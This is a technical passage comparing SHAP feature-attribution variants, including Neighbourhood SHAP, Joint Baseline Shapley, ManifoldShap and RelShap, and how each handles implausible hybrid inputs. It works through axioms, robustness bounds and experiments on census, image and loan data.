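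A similar reversal occurred in the Boston housing data. In the target district, about 19% of residents were labelled "lower status". The correlation between this share and house prices is −0.76 overall, but +0.15 among districts within one percentage point of the target. Neighbourhood SHAP accordingly gave the feature a positive attribution. Both local correlations are weak, and the Boston dataset has only 506 rows, so few districts fall within such a narrow band. The correlations are also calculated from recorded outcomes, not model predictions, so they are only indirect evidence about the models.

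Ghalebikesabi and colleagues also used the attributions to predict the model's output for altered versions of the target. Small bandwidths gave smaller errors close to the target, as expected from a method fitted to nearby comparisons. The advantage was larger in data sets with fewer features. They attribute this to the difficulty of measuring distance when there are many features.

### Bandwidth and the scale of features

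A small neighbourhood contains few effective donors, so its averages are noisy. In a ten-feature model of the bicycle data, the standard error of Neighbourhood SHAP's attribution for hour of day was about 582 at the smallest bandwidths and fell to 131 at the largest, compared with about 128 for marginal SHAP.

The noise also appears in a simulated example where the model outputs x₃ if x₁ or x₂ exceeds 1, and 0 otherwise. The target point has the value 1.001 on all three features. Features 1 and 2 play identical roles, so their exact attributions must be equal. Over ten runs, marginal SHAP gave each 0.090, whereas Neighbourhood SHAP gave them 0.063 and 0.074.

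Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest choosing σ so that the nearest 25% of rows hold no more than 75% of the weight. They also recommend plotting the attributions over a range of bandwidths. This takes little extra computation because only the weights change, so the model does not have to run on the hybrids again. If a feature's attribution changes sign along the plot, the feature has a different role locally than in the population. Repeated sign changes at small bandwidths are more likely to be noise.

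A distance also requires a common scale for different kinds of features. In their experiments, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues standardised the numerical features and counted each categorical mismatch as a distance of 1, so a different sex counts as much as one standard deviation of age. The choice of scale can greatly change a donor's weight. If an analyst instead standardised a yes/no column as a number, a mismatch would count as 2 for an evenly split column and about 10 for a column in which 1% of people answer yes. With σ = 1, the weight of a donor that differs only in that column would fall from 0.37 to 0.02 if the column is evenly split and to almost zero if only 1% answer yes.

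Aas and colleagues face the same difficulty because the Mahalanobis distance only works on numbers. They mention converting categories into yes/no columns, but a feature with hundreds of categories would need hundreds of them. They also point to distance measures designed for mixed data. For data with many features, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend replacing Euclidean distance with one derived from a random forest. Any of these distances is harder to discuss with a loan applicant than a cohort rule such as "age within five years".

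### Why is this prediction different from its neighbours'?

Neighbourhood SHAP compares a prediction with the average for similar inputs, while marginal SHAP compares it with the average for all inputs. Suppose a credit model puts an applicant's risk at 30%, against an average of 12% for all applicants and 27% for similar ones. Marginal SHAP divides the 18-point difference from the overall average among the features, and Neighbourhood SHAP divides the 3-point difference from the local average. If the applicant and the similar applicants have all missed payments, Neighbourhood SHAP will probably attribute little to the missed payments, even if they are the main reason that the whole group has a high risk. An applicant who asks why their risk is so high therefore needs the comparison with all applicants, but the local comparison is more useful for explaining why two similar applicants received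 different scores.

The local totals can be very small, as with the 0.03 for target A. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues therefore often divide each set of attributions by its standard deviation before comparing methods. This makes relative sizes easier to see but hides how small the totals were. They also propose reporting the difference between marginal and Neighbourhood SHAP, which they call Anti-Neighbourhood SHAP, to show what the local attributions leave out. For A in the altered model, this difference is (−0.64, 1.16), so it contains most of the distortion caused by the impossible input.

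The same researchers also propose Smoothed SHAP, which averages the finished SHAP attributions of rows near the target:

smoothed φᵢ = Σ d(z) φᵢ(z) / Σ d(z), summing over rows z near the target

Here φᵢ(z) is feature i's attribution when z is the row being explained. Smoothing is meant to deal with unstable attributions or uncertain measurements, such as a person's weight, which changes during the day. It does not make the inputs more realistic, because each φᵢ(z) is still computed by comparing z with the whole population, using the ordinary hybrids.

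Ghalebikesabi and colleagues tested smoothing by making a feature less precise or adding noise to it, then checking how well the smoothed attributions recovered the original ones. When they replaced hourly humidity with its daily average in the bicycle data, smoothing reduced the mean squared error from 291.9 to 287.8. When they added random noise to humidity instead, smoothing reduced the error from 195.0 to 190.7. The improvement was proportionally larger in the census income data, where they replaced exact ages with broad age groups and the error fell from 0.0037 to 0.0030.

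## What happens when the model's output is multiplied by the input's density?

Where the distance-based methods take weighted averages, Joint Baseline Shapley, which Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues proposed in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, multiplies the model's output for a hybrid by the hybrid's probability density p, which measures how common such inputs are:

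v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest) × p(x_S, b_rest)

As in baseline Shapley, b is one fixed reference input. If all the features are categorical, p is the share of the population with a given combination of values. An impossible hybrid has p = 0, so its v(S) is zero whatever the model outputs.

The method is equivalent to running baseline Shapley on f times p, so its attributions add up to f(x)p(x) − f(b)p(b) instead of f(x) − f(b).

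In the children example, target A has a child at school, and the reference, (0,0), is someone without children. The altered model outputs −5 for the impossible input (1,0) and otherwise matches the original, f = x₁.

| Coalition | Hybrid | Share of population | Baseline Shapley, original model | Baseline Shapley, altered model | Joint Baseline Shapley, either model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0) | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
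| {1} | (1,0) | 0 | 1 | −5 | 0 |
| {2} | (0,1) | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1,2} | (1,1) | 0.45 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Attributions | | | (1, 0) | (−2, 3) | (0.225, 0.225) |

The alteration has no effect on Joint Baseline Shapley. But the method also gives the two features equal credit for a model that uses only the first. The product of the model's output f and the density p is zero until both features have A's values, so both are equally necessary to reach 0.45.

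Yeh and colleagues also define a random version, which averages f times p over many references drawn from a chosen distribution. If the references come from the population, A's attributions are about (0.146, 0.101).

### The axioms and the uniqueness theorem

Shapley's axioms cover only the step from v(S) to the attributions. Yeh and colleagues propose seven conditions for the earlier step, from the model and the density to v(S):

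- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its value function is the same weighted sum of theirs. The same holds for weighted sums of densities.
- Symmetry: if the model, density, target and reference are all symmetric in two features, adding either feature to a coalition gives the same value.
- Dummy: adding a feature changes nothing if neither the model nor the density depends on it.
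- Null: v(∅) depends only on the model's output and the density at the reference.
- Efficiency: v(N) − v(∅) equals f(x)p(x) − f(b)p(b).
- Set relevance: v(S) depends only on the outputs and densities of inputs that have the target's values on S.
- Robustness: a small change in the model, measured in a way that gives less weight to rare inputs, causes only a small change in v(S).

They prove that f times p is the only value function that meets all seven. The proof has four steps:

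1. By set relevance, only inputs with the target's values on S matter. We can therefore replace f and p with versions that always use those values, whatever is entered for the features in S.
2. These new versions don't depend on the features in S, so by the dummy axiom, v(S) equals v(∅) for them.
3. By the null axiom, v(∅) depends only on the new versions' values at the reference. These are the original model's output and density at the hybrid, so v(S) is a function of those two numbers alone.
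4. By linearity, doubling either number doubles v(S). The function must be a constant times their product, and efficiency sets the constant to 1.

This argument relies mostly on linearity in the density and an efficiency axiom that contains f times p, both of which already favour a product. It does not use symmetry or robustness. If these two conditions did not refer to p, v(S) could be the model's output times almost any function of the density. Robustness would only require that this function never exceed some fixed multiple of the density, so a rule that gives a hybrid full weight above a density cutoff and no weight below it would also qualify.

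Step 4 also uses a stronger form of linearity in the density than Yeh and colleagues state in their appendix. Step 4 multiplies p by any number, but the appendix allows only mixtures, where the weights add up to 1. That restriction makes sense because twice a probability density is not a probability density. With only mixtures allowed, the output times (C + D × density) would pass Step 4 for any constants C and D, including C = 1 and D = 0, which gives baseline Shapley. Efficiency or robustness would then have to rule out a nonzero C. The theorem shows that the seven conditions lead to this formula, but someone who wants to explain f has little reason to accept all of them.

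### What the robustness condition allows

The precise condition compares two models, f₁ and f₂. A value function is robust if there is a constant T such that, for any ε:

if |f₁(x) − f₂(x)| × p(x) ≤ ε for every input x, then |v₁(S) − v₂(S)| ≤ Tε for every coalition S

The models may differ greatly where the density is low. With ε = 0.01, their outputs can differ by 0.01 where the density is 1, by 1 where it is 0.01, and by 100 where it is 0.0001.

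Joint Baseline Shapley meets the condition with T = 1. If h is the hybrid for coalition S, the change in v(S) is |f₁(h) − f₂(h)| × p(h). This is at most ε, because h is one of the inputs that the condition covers. An attribution is an average of differences between two values of v, so it can change by at most 2ε. The random version averages such terms and has the same bound. Baseline Shapley lacks the factor p(h), so v(S) can change by as much as ε/p(h), which has no upper limit.

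Conditional SHAP includes the density, but then divides by it:

v(S) = ∫ f(x_S, u) p(x_S, u) du / p(x_S)

Here u stands for the absent features. The condition limits how much the product inside the integral can change. But p(x_S) can be arbitrarily small if the target's values on S are rare, so dividing by it can greatly magnify a tiny change.

Multiplying the model's output by the input's density limits how much the model's behavior at rare inputs can affect the attributions, as a slightly modified version of Yeh and colleagues' counterexample shows. Two independent features follow standard normal distributions, the model is f₁ = x₁, and the input being explained is (0, 4). A second model adds 100 to the output whenever x₂ is at least 4, which happens for about three inputs in 100,000. The density p there is at most 0.000053, so the output times p changes by at most 0.0053. Switching to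 the second model raises conditional SHAP's v({2}) from 0 to 100, but raises Joint Baseline Shapley's v({2}), with (0, 0) as the reference, from 0 to only 0.0053.

However, the prediction for the target has also risen from 0 to 100, so its explanation should change. If targets can be arbitrarily rare, any method with v(N) = f(x) will violate the robustness condition, so the condition conflicts with the usual requirement that attributions account for the whole prediction.

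Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, instead measure a change in the model by its largest size over all inputs that can occur. Conditional SHAP is robust by this measure because its v(S) is an average of outputs for possible inputs and can't change by more than the largest change among them. In the example, the largest change and the change in v({2}) are both 100. The corresponding guarantee for marginal SHAP and baseline Shapley requires a limit on the change over all inputs, including impossible ones. However, Lin and colleagues' guarantee against small changes in the target is weaker for conditional SHAP than for the other two.

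Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, criticise Yeh and colleagues' condition for a different reason. If someone leaves a model unchanged in a region that contains 99% of the data but changes it without limit elsewhere, Joint Baseline Shapley offers no guarantee, because a change of 10,000 in the output at a hybrid with density 0.0001 still changes v(S) by 1. This is mainly a concern for models with unbounded outputs. If the output is a probability, it can change by at most 1, so v(S) can change by at most the hybrid's density.

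### Tests on census data and images

To test robustness, Yeh and colleagues compared two neural networks that predict income from US census data, as Frye and colleagues had done. The original network depends partly on sex, and the second is an altered version that agrees with it on almost all the test data. From the original to the altered network, the average attribution for sex fell sharply and became negative with baseline Shapley and marginal SHAP. It fell by more than half with two estimates of conditional SHAP, and only slightly with both versions of Joint Baseline Shapley.

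The result supports the claim of robustness, but a stable attribution isn't necessarily correct. Taufiq and colleagues found less encouraging results with data on criminal defendants and on crime in US communities. On realistic inputs, their altered models relied only on a race-related feature. But the random version of Joint Baseline Shapley more often gave the top rank to a column the models didn't use on those inputs. That column was correlated with race, and Taufiq and colleagues suggest it received credit because the density depends on the two in similar ways.

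The image experiment used a network that recognises 50 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Yeh and colleagues removed the pixels with the highest attributions first and tracked how quickly the output fell. A smaller area under the resulting curve means a faster fall, and so a better ranking of the pixels. They averaged the results over 50 images:

| Method | Area for f times p | Area for f alone |
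|---|---|---|
| Joint Baseline Shapley | 0.207 | 0.549 |
| Baseline Shapley | 0.27 | 0.504 |
| Conditional SHAP, estimated by a neural network | 0.348 | 0.556 |

Joint Baseline Shapley was best at finding the pixels that matter for the product of the model's output and the input's density, but baseline Shapley was better for the output alone. Yeh and colleagues likewise suggest that their method highlights pixels that affect both the prediction and the density. In a photograph of an alligator, for example, it concentrated on the head, while the other two methods highlighted the whole animal.

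A second test measured the correlation between the total attribution of random sets of pixels and the drop caused by removing them. Joint Baseline Shapley had the highest correlation, at 0.182, compared with 0.132 for baseline Shapley and 0.119 for conditional SHAP, but all three were weak.

A shortcut may have contributed to these differences. For Joint Baseline Shapley only, the researchers set v(S) to zero whenever S contained fewer than 80% of the pixels, because an image with so many pixels replaced has a very low density. The method therefore compared each photograph only with lightly masked versions of itself.

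### Explaining f times p instead of f

Taufiq and colleagues' main objection is that the attributions describe the wrong function. They give an example with two independent standard normal features and a model that uses only the first:

f(x) = exp(x₁²/2)

The density is p(x) = exp(−x₁²/2) × exp(−x₂²/2) / 2π. When we multiply the two, the terms in x₁ cancel:

f(x) × p(x) = exp(−x₂²/2) / 2π

The product depends only on feature 2, which the model ignores. Take the target (2, 1) and the reference (0, 0). The model's output rises from 1 at the reference to 7.39 at the target, and baseline Shapley attributes the whole increase of 6.39 to feature 1. These are the values for Joint Baseline Shapley:

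| Coalition | Model's output | Density | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| {1} | 7.39 | 0.022 | 0.159 |
| {2} | 1 | 0.097 | 0.097 |
| {1,2} | 7.39 | 0.013 | 0.097 |

The attributions are (0, −0.063). Taufiq and colleagues computed the random version for 500 simulated inputs, and feature 2 ranked first for all of them.

They chose this model so that the terms would cancel exactly, and it is unusual because its average output over the population is infinite. A less extreme model, f = exp(x₁²/4), has a finite average but a similar problem. For the same target, feature 1 raises the output from 1 to 2.72, yet Joint Baseline Shapley gives attributions of (−0.081, −0.043). Feature 1's attribution is negative because the feature lowers the density by more than it raises the output.

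When the target is rarer than the reference, the attributions can add up to a negative number even though the model's output is higher for the target. Suppose the model gives an applicant a 30% risk of default and the reference person a 12% risk, and people like the applicant are a tenth as common as people like the reference. In units of the reference's density, f times p is 0.12 for the reference and 0.03 for the applicant. The attributions must then add up to -0.09, although they were meant to explain why the applicant's risk is high.

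When the reference is the mean, the problem grows with the number of features. With 20 independent standard normal features, the density at a typical person is about 1/22,000 of the density at the mean. The total is therefore close to −f(b)p(b) unless the model's output is thousands of times higher for the target than for the reference.

In one of Yeh and colleagues' examples, the model is 10x₁ − 10x₂, the three features are independent standard normals, and the target is (3, −3, 10). Feature 3 is an outlier that the model ignores. They report that Joint Baseline Shapley gave it low importance, and they count any value of zero or less as ideal. But the attributions are about (0.0036, 0.0036, −0.0072) when computed with the exact density and the mean as reference. Feature 3 has the largest absolute attribution because its extreme value makes every hybrid that contains it almost impossible.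 The attributions add up to nearly zero, although the model outputs 60 for the target and 0 for the reference.

### Adding a constant

Features can receive nonzero attributions even when the model gives everyone the same output. If f = 1 in the children example, v(S) is the hybrid's share of the population. For target A, the values are 0.45 for no features, 0 for {1}, 0.10 for {2} and 0.45 for both. Feature 1 lowers v by 0.45 when it is added first and raises it by 0.35 when it is added second, so its attribution is −0.05. Feature 2's attribution is 0.05. Because the predictions are all the same, these attributions reflect only how common the combinations are.

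It follows that adding a constant to a model changes its attributions. By linearity, adding c to f = x₁ adds c times (−0.05, 0.05), so A's attributions become:

(0.225 − 0.05c, 0.225 + 0.05c)

With c = 10, the attributions are (−0.275, 0.725). The difference between any two people's predictions is the same as before, but now the feature that the model uses appears to lower A's output. Adding a constant doesn't change the attributions in marginal or conditional SHAP, because it raises every v(S) by the same amount and the Shapley formula uses only differences between these values.

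This matters in practice because the zero point of an output is often arbitrary. A model that predicts temperature would have different attributions in Celsius and kelvin, although the two scales differ only in their zero point. A classifier can report either the probability of default or the probability of repayment, which is 1 minus the first. In ordinary SHAP, switching between them only reverses the signs of the attributions. In Joint Baseline Shapley, A's two features have equal attributions, (0.225, 0.225), for the model x₁ but unequal ones, (−0.275, −0.175), for 1 − x₁.

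### Changing a feature's units

The attributions can also depend on how the data records a feature. A density is a probability per unit, so it changes when the units do. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, use the standard formula for this change to criticise methods that treat low density as a sign of an unusual input. If g converts a single feature to new units, the formula is:

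new density at g(x) = old density at x ÷ |g′(x)|

The derivative g′(x) measures how much the conversion stretches the scale near x. A linear conversion, such as euros to thousands of euros, stretches the scale equally everywhere, so all the attributions are multiplied by the same factor and their relative sizes don't change. A nonlinear conversion, such as taking logarithms, stretches some parts of the scale more than others.

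Suppose a model uses only income, and predicts a 20% chance of loan approval at 20,000 euros and a 40% chance at 80,000. The density per thousand euros is 0.016 at the lower income and 0.004 at the higher one. With the lower income as the reference, income's attribution is 0.4 × 0.004 − 0.2 × 0.016 = −0.0016. If we use the natural logarithm of income instead, both densities are 0.32, and the attribution is 0.4 × 0.32 − 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.064. The attribution changes sign even though the people and the predictions are the same.

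Taufiq and colleagues' example is just as sensitive to units. If each feature is recorded as a percentile from 0 to 1, the density is 1 everywhere and Joint Baseline Shapley becomes baseline Shapley. The attributions for the same target change from (0, −0.063) to (6.39, 0), so the only nonzero attribution is now for the feature the model uses instead of the one it ignores.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, some reversible transformation of the data can give every point almost any chosen density, though the transformation may have to mix several features. They also show that ratios of densities do not depend on the representation. Conditional SHAP avoids the problem because its weight for a hybrid, p(x_S, u) / (p(x_S) p(u)), is such a ratio, and the stretching factors for individual features cancel. Marginal SHAP avoids it because it uses no densities.

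### Is there still a reason to include the density?

Yeh and colleagues want a method that runs the model on hybrids but limits the influence of its outputs for unrealistic ones. Multiplying by the density does this with modest computation. Each coalition needs one model output and one density, whereas conditional SHAP needs either many samples or a second network trained to estimate its averages. In the image experiment, training that network took 2,976 seconds, compared with 74 seconds for the classifier used to estimate the density.

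They also interpret f times p as the joint density of the outcome and the input, which holds if f accurately estimates the probability of the outcome. In the children example, A's value of 0.45 is the share of people who have A's features and an outcome of 1. Someone who wants to know what makes a combination of features and outcome common could use these attributions, but a rejected loan applicant asks a different question. The interpretation also doesn't extend to models that predict a price or a temperature.

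Dividing by the total density would turn v(S) back into an average of predictions, so adding a constant would no longer matter. But this would largely undo the method. Yeh and colleagues point out that if the random version draws its references uniformly, dividing its v(S) by a suitable multiple of p(x_S) gives conditional SHAP. For A and coalition {2}, feature 1 is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the random version gives half of 0.45, or 0.225. The share of people with children is 0.55, and dividing 0.225 by half of that share gives 0.818, the conditional value.

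The division that makes v(S) an average of predictions also breaks the robustness bound. The bound requires that large changes in the predictions for rare people not affect the attributions, so giving it up is probably worthwhile for anyone who wants to explain those predictions. The density can still help to identify unrealistic hybrids without multiplying the output. For example, Taufiq and colleagues' ManifoldShap discards hybrids whose density is below a cutoff.

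## What happens when implausible inputs are discarded?

ManifoldShap, the method that Taufiq and colleagues proposed, uses plausibility only to decide which hybrids to keep. The user first chooses a plausible region Z, the set of inputs that count as realistic. For each coalition, the method discards the hybrids outside Z and averages the model's outputs for the rest:

v(S) = Σ 1[hybrid in Z] × f(x_S, z_rest) / Σ 1[hybrid in Z], summing over the background rows z

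The indicator 1[hybrid in Z] is 1 for a hybrid inside the region and 0 for one outside. So v(S) is a weighted average like those in the distance-based methods, except that every weight is 0 or 1. If Z contains every possible input, the result is marginal SHAP. Since v(S) is an average of predictions, adding a constant to the model's output doesn't change the attributions, unlike in Joint Baseline Shapley.

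Taufiq and colleagues write the definition in the notation of causal inference:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z ]

The "do" means setting the features in S directly to the target's values. If the features affect each other, setting one may shift the others. In most of the experiments, the model's inputs don't affect each other, so the hybrids are the same as in marginal SHAP.

The attributions add up to f(x) − E[ f(X) | X ∈ Z ], the target's prediction minus the average prediction within the region.

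One way to compute an attribution for feature i is rejection sampling:

1. Shuffle the features, and let S be those that come before i.
2. Draw a background row and make a hybrid with the target's values on S and i. If it lies outside Z, draw again until one lies inside.
3. Do the same with the target's values on S only.
4. Record the difference between the model's outputs for the two hybrids.
5. Repeat many times and average the differences.

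If a share q of a coalition's hybrids is plausible, each accepted hybrid takes 1/q draws on average.

### Two ways to define the region

The density region contains every input whose probability density exceeds a threshold ε. The mass region uses the highest threshold that keeps at least a chosen share α of the data, such as 99%, inside the region. Taufiq and colleagues prove that no region of smaller volume holds as much of the data.

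They recommend choosing α rather than ε, because densities vary so much with the number and scale of the features that no single ε suits every data set. They estimate the density of held-out rows and set the threshold at, say, the 1st percentile of those densities. The choice of α is still arbitrary. The region also depends on the features' units, because densities do, so recording log income instead of income can change which people fall outside it.

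### The impossible input, discarded

In the children example, feature 1 is "has a child at school" and feature 2 is "has children". Let Z contain the three combinations that occur, (0,0), (0,1) and (1,1), and leave out the impossible (1,0). These are the values for the model f = x₁:

| Coalition | Hybrids kept for A | v(S) for A | Hybrids kept for B | v(S) for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | all real people | 0.45 | all real people | 0.45 |
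| {1} | (1,1) | 1 | (0,0) and (0,1) | 0 |
| {2} | (0,1) 55%, (1,1) 45% | 0.45 | (0,0) | 0 |
| {1,2} | (1,1) | 1 | (0,0) | 0 |
| Attributions | | (0.55, 0) | | (−0.225, −0.225) |

The altered model, which outputs −5 for (1,0), gets the same attributions because the method never uses that output. A's attributions also match those from marginal SHAP on the original model. But the method assigns half of B's total to "has children" (feature 2), which the model ignores. Fixing feature 2 at "no children" leaves only one plausible hybrid, which has no child at school, so the average output falls from 0.45 to 0, as if the model used feature 2.

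This doesn't happen to A's feature 2, because people with children may or may not have a child at school. Both hybrids are plausible, so they keep their marginal SHAP weights of 55% and 45%. Conditional SHAP would weight them 18% and 82%, the shares among people who have children. A dependence between features therefore affects ManifoldShap's weights only if it rules out a combination, not if it just makes one less common.

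### When does an unused feature receive zero?

Taufiq and colleagues prove the unused-feature property for regions shaped like a box, where one can check each feature separately:

Z = Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_d

They also require that the unused feature's values always fall within the box's range for that feature. The children example breaks the condition because each feature can be 0 or 1, so a box would have to contain all four combinations, including (1,0). More generally, every value in a hybrid comes from a real row, so a box that contains all the real rows also contains all the hybrids, and the filter removes nothing.

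The proof works as long as the unused feature doesn't affect whether an input belongs to Z, so Z need not be a full box and can have any shape in the other features. But a feature that depends on others usually does affect membership in Z, and such features are the ones that produce unrealistic hybrids.

Discarding implausible inputs can give credit to a feature that the model ignores, even if that feature is independent of the others. For example, if the model is f = x₁² and the two features are independent standard normals, a disc with a radius of about 3.7 holds 99.9% of the data. If inputs outside the disc are discarded, revealing feature 2 for the target (0, 3.5) restricts x₁ to between about −1.25 and 1.25. The average of x₁² falls from 0.99 to 0.42, and the attributions are about (−0.71, −0.29).

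Taufiq and colleagues reply that a zero would itself be misleading. They define a second model, h, which equals f inside Z and 0 outside. If membership of Z depends on feature i, so does h. The two models give the same outputs on realistic inputs, so those inputs alone cannot show that the feature is unused. In the children example, h is x₁ × x₂, which uses both features.

This is a fair defence of B's attributions, but it doesn't explain A's, where feature 2 receives exactly zero even though h uses it too. A reader comparing the two explanations could conclude that "has children" matters for one person and not the other, when the difference comes only from which hybrids the region removed.

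### What the method guarantees

If two models agree everywhere in Z, their attributions are identical. If they differ by at most δ in Z, each v(S) differs by at most δ, since it is an average of outputs in Z. Both results hold however the models behave outside Z.

Taufiq and colleagues show that marginal and conditional SHAP, like Joint Baseline Shapley, lack this guarantee when Z holds less than 100% of the data. For conditional SHAP, the proof uses the empty coalition, whose value is the average prediction. Adding 100 to the model's output outside a region that holds 99.9% of the data raises that average by 0.1, and a larger addition raises it further. But the change affects predictions for one real person in a thousand, and many users would want an explanation to reflect it. If Z contained everyone who could occur, conditional SHAP would also pass the test.

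With the density region, ManifoldShap also meets the robustness condition that Yeh and colleagues proposed for Joint Baseline Shapley. If the difference between two models, multiplied by the density, is at most δ everywhere, the models differ by less than δ/ε in Z, where the density exceeds ε. So v(S) changes by at most δ/ε, compared with δ for Joint Baseline Shapley. A lower threshold keeps more hybrids but weakens the guarantee. With ε = 0.001, the bound is 1,000δ.

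Among all methods that average the model over some distribution of inputs and ignore changes outside Z, ManifoldShap uses the distribution closest to the original hybrids. Taufiq and colleagues measure closeness by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. They conclude that ManifoldShap is the best approximation to marginal SHAP among these methods.

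But other methods achieve the same distance. Suppose a coalition has three hybrids with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the first is implausible. ManifoldShap gives the other two 60% and 40%. Giving them 80% and 20% results in the same total variation from the original, 0.5. If the model outputs 1 for the second hybrid and 0 for the third, v(S) is 0.6 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. The theorem therefore doesn't require keeping the remaining hybrids in their original proportions, although that is a natural choice.

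### Tests with altered models

For their main simulation, Taufiq and colleagues generated two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.85. The original model outputs feature 1 and ignores feature 2. The altered model adds five times feature 2, but only outside a region meant to hold 99.9% of the data, so the two models are practically identical on real inputs. For 500 points, the researchers recorded how often each method gave the larger absolute attribution to feature 2:

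| Method | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP without a filter | 0% | over 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |
| Random version of Joint Baseline Shapley | about 20% | more than ManifoldShap |
| Conditional SHAP | over 30% | more than ManifoldShap |

The filter slightly reduces accuracy for the original model and prevents most of the damage from the alteration. The rise from 4% to 10% is odd, because ManifoldShap's attributions shouldn't change if it discards everything outside the region where the models agree. Errors in estimating the region or the averages may be responsible.

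The ranking test counts any credit for feature 2 as a mistake. This favors marginal SHAP and ManifoldShap over conditional SHAP, which gives credit to correlated features by design.

ManifoldShap kept its advantage with many features. In data with 100, 200 or 500 features, all correlated at 0.9, the model again used only feature 1 on nearly all real inputs and responded strongly to feature 2 elsewhere. Marginal SHAP ranked feature 2 first for more than 90% of the points, while ManifoldShap ranked feature 1 first for more than 80%. The random version of Joint Baseline Shapley always ranked the unused feature first for the model exp(x₁²/2), but ManifoldShap ranked x₁ first for over 98% of the points.

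Taufiq and colleagues also tested ManifoldShap on the data about criminal defendants and US communities, using the models that relied on race for realistic inputs and on added columns for all others. ManifoldShap ranked the race-related feature first for most points and never ranked an added column first. Marginal SHAP, conditional SHAP and the random version of Joint Baseline Shapley all ranked an added column first more often than they ranked race first.

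These two tests gave ManifoldShap an unusual advantage because the researchers used the same classifier to decide where the model should change its behaviour and which hybrids to discard. An auditor who suspects manipulation would have to estimate the region independently, and hybrids near the boundary could still reveal the wrong behaviour.

### Thin regions

When features are strongly correlated, the plausible region is thin and few hybrids fall inside it. The table shows how the attributions change as the correlation rises in an example with two standard normal features, the model f = x₁ and the target (2, 2), where the plausible region is the smallest one that holds 99% of the data.

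| Correlation | Hybrids kept for coalition {2} | ManifoldShap | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 0.5 | 83% | (1.85, 0.15) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| 0.85 | 31% | (1.44, 0.56) | (1.15, 0.85) |
| 0.99 | 4% | (1.04, 0.96) | (1.01, 0.99) |

At a correlation of 0.99, fixing feature 2 at 2 leaves only values of feature 1 between about 1.7 and 2.3. Either feature alone then reveals most of the prediction, so the feature the model doesn't use receives nearly half of the credit. Taufiq and colleagues found the same in simulations and call it a potential failure mode. The average also becomes noisy, because only about four of every 100 background rows produce a usable hybrid.

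*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines the extreme case in which all the data lie on the diagonal of a square, so the two features are always equal. It proves that, for a broad class of step-shaped models, marginal SHAP attributions carry no information about the model's behaviour on the diagonal, because changing the model elsewhere can produce any attributions. Filtering prevents this by discarding hybrids away from the diagonal, but it leaves almost nothing to average. If Z is the diagonal itself, a hybrid almost never falls inside it and v(S) is undefined. If Z is a narrow band around the diagonal, fixing either feature leaves only hybrids almost identical to the target, so the two features split the total equally whichever one the model uses.

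Cohort Shapley gave every feature an equal share for a similar reason when no other row matched any of the target's values. ManifoldShap reaches equal shares later because it can build new inputs, but only if the plausible region includes some of them.

### Thresholds and excluded targets

A high threshold can make a region thin even if the data are not. In the children example, a threshold of 5% of the population keeps all three real combinations, but a threshold of 20% discards (0,1), the 10% of people who have children but none at school. Only (0,0) and (1,1) remain, so each feature determines the other, and A's attributions change from (0.55, 0) to (0.25, 0.25).

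Taufiq and colleagues tested this with data scattered closely around a sine wave and a model that used only the first feature. When the region held all the data, ManifoldShap matched marginal SHAP and gave the second feature zero attribution. As they shrank the region to 90%, 85% and 80% of the data, the second feature's attributions spread out, and at 80% they were no longer centred on zero.

The higher threshold in the children example also means that predictions for people with children but none at school can't be explained, because ManifoldShap is defined only for targets inside Z. With the 99% region, one real person in a hundred has no explanation, and these are the people with the most unusual combinations of features. A bank can't tell such an applicant that their data were too rare to explain. It could enlarge the region to include the applicant, but that would also admit other inputs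 of equally low density, perhaps including some that are impossible. For the same reason, ManifoldShap can't explain why a fraud or fault detector flagged an outlier that lies outside the region.

### Rules instead of a density

Some impossible feature combinations break rules that can be stated explicitly, so excluding them requires no density threshold. Restricting SHAP with such rules predates ManifoldShap's successors. *Attribution-Scores in Data Management and Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) describes conditioning the distribution behind SHAP on logical constraints, and *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP score in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024) treats a set of constraints as the event that an input satisfies all of them. In *RelShap*, Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) turned the idea into a working method that collects many of the rules automatically.

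Their method is for data from a relational database, which stores information in linked tables. Analysts usually merge these into a single table before training a model, and the rules that connected the columns are lost. RelShap counts an input as consistent if it satisfies three kinds of rule:

- Functional dependencies, where one or more columns determine another. For example, age determines life stage ("young", "middle" or "older").
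- Domain constraints, which limit a column's values depending on another column. If the region is North America, the currency must be the US dollar, the Canadian dollar or the Mexican peso.
- Denial constraints, which forbid certain combinations. If three yes/no columns encode one category, only one of them can be "yes".

The program reads rules from the database's design and from the query that merged the tables. It also searches the merged data for dependencies that hold without exception, by default only those in which at most two columns determine another. The user then reviews the rules and decides which to apply.

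Where ManifoldShap discards an inconsistent hybrid, RelShap can often repair it. If a coalition contains age, the program adds life stage to the coalition, so both take the target's values. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a rejected loan applicant aged 35. The coalition contains only age, and the background row is an unemployed 63-year-old:

| Method | Age | Life stage | Employment | Total transactions |
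|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 35 | older | unemployed | 114 |
| RelShap with rules | 35 | middle | unemployed | 114 |
| RelShap with rules and source records | 35 | middle | self-employed | 119 |

ManifoldShap would discard this background row entirely, while RelShap keeps the row's plausible values. In the full calculation, Kernel SHAP gave life stage the largest attribution (0.23), but RelShap gave it zero and ranked age first.

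The last row of the table uses an optional mode that traces each row back to its source. Only one applicant in the database is 35, so the program fills in everything else from that applicant's record. This brings back the problem of unique values, because knowing the age now reveals the entire prediction, even if the model ignores age.

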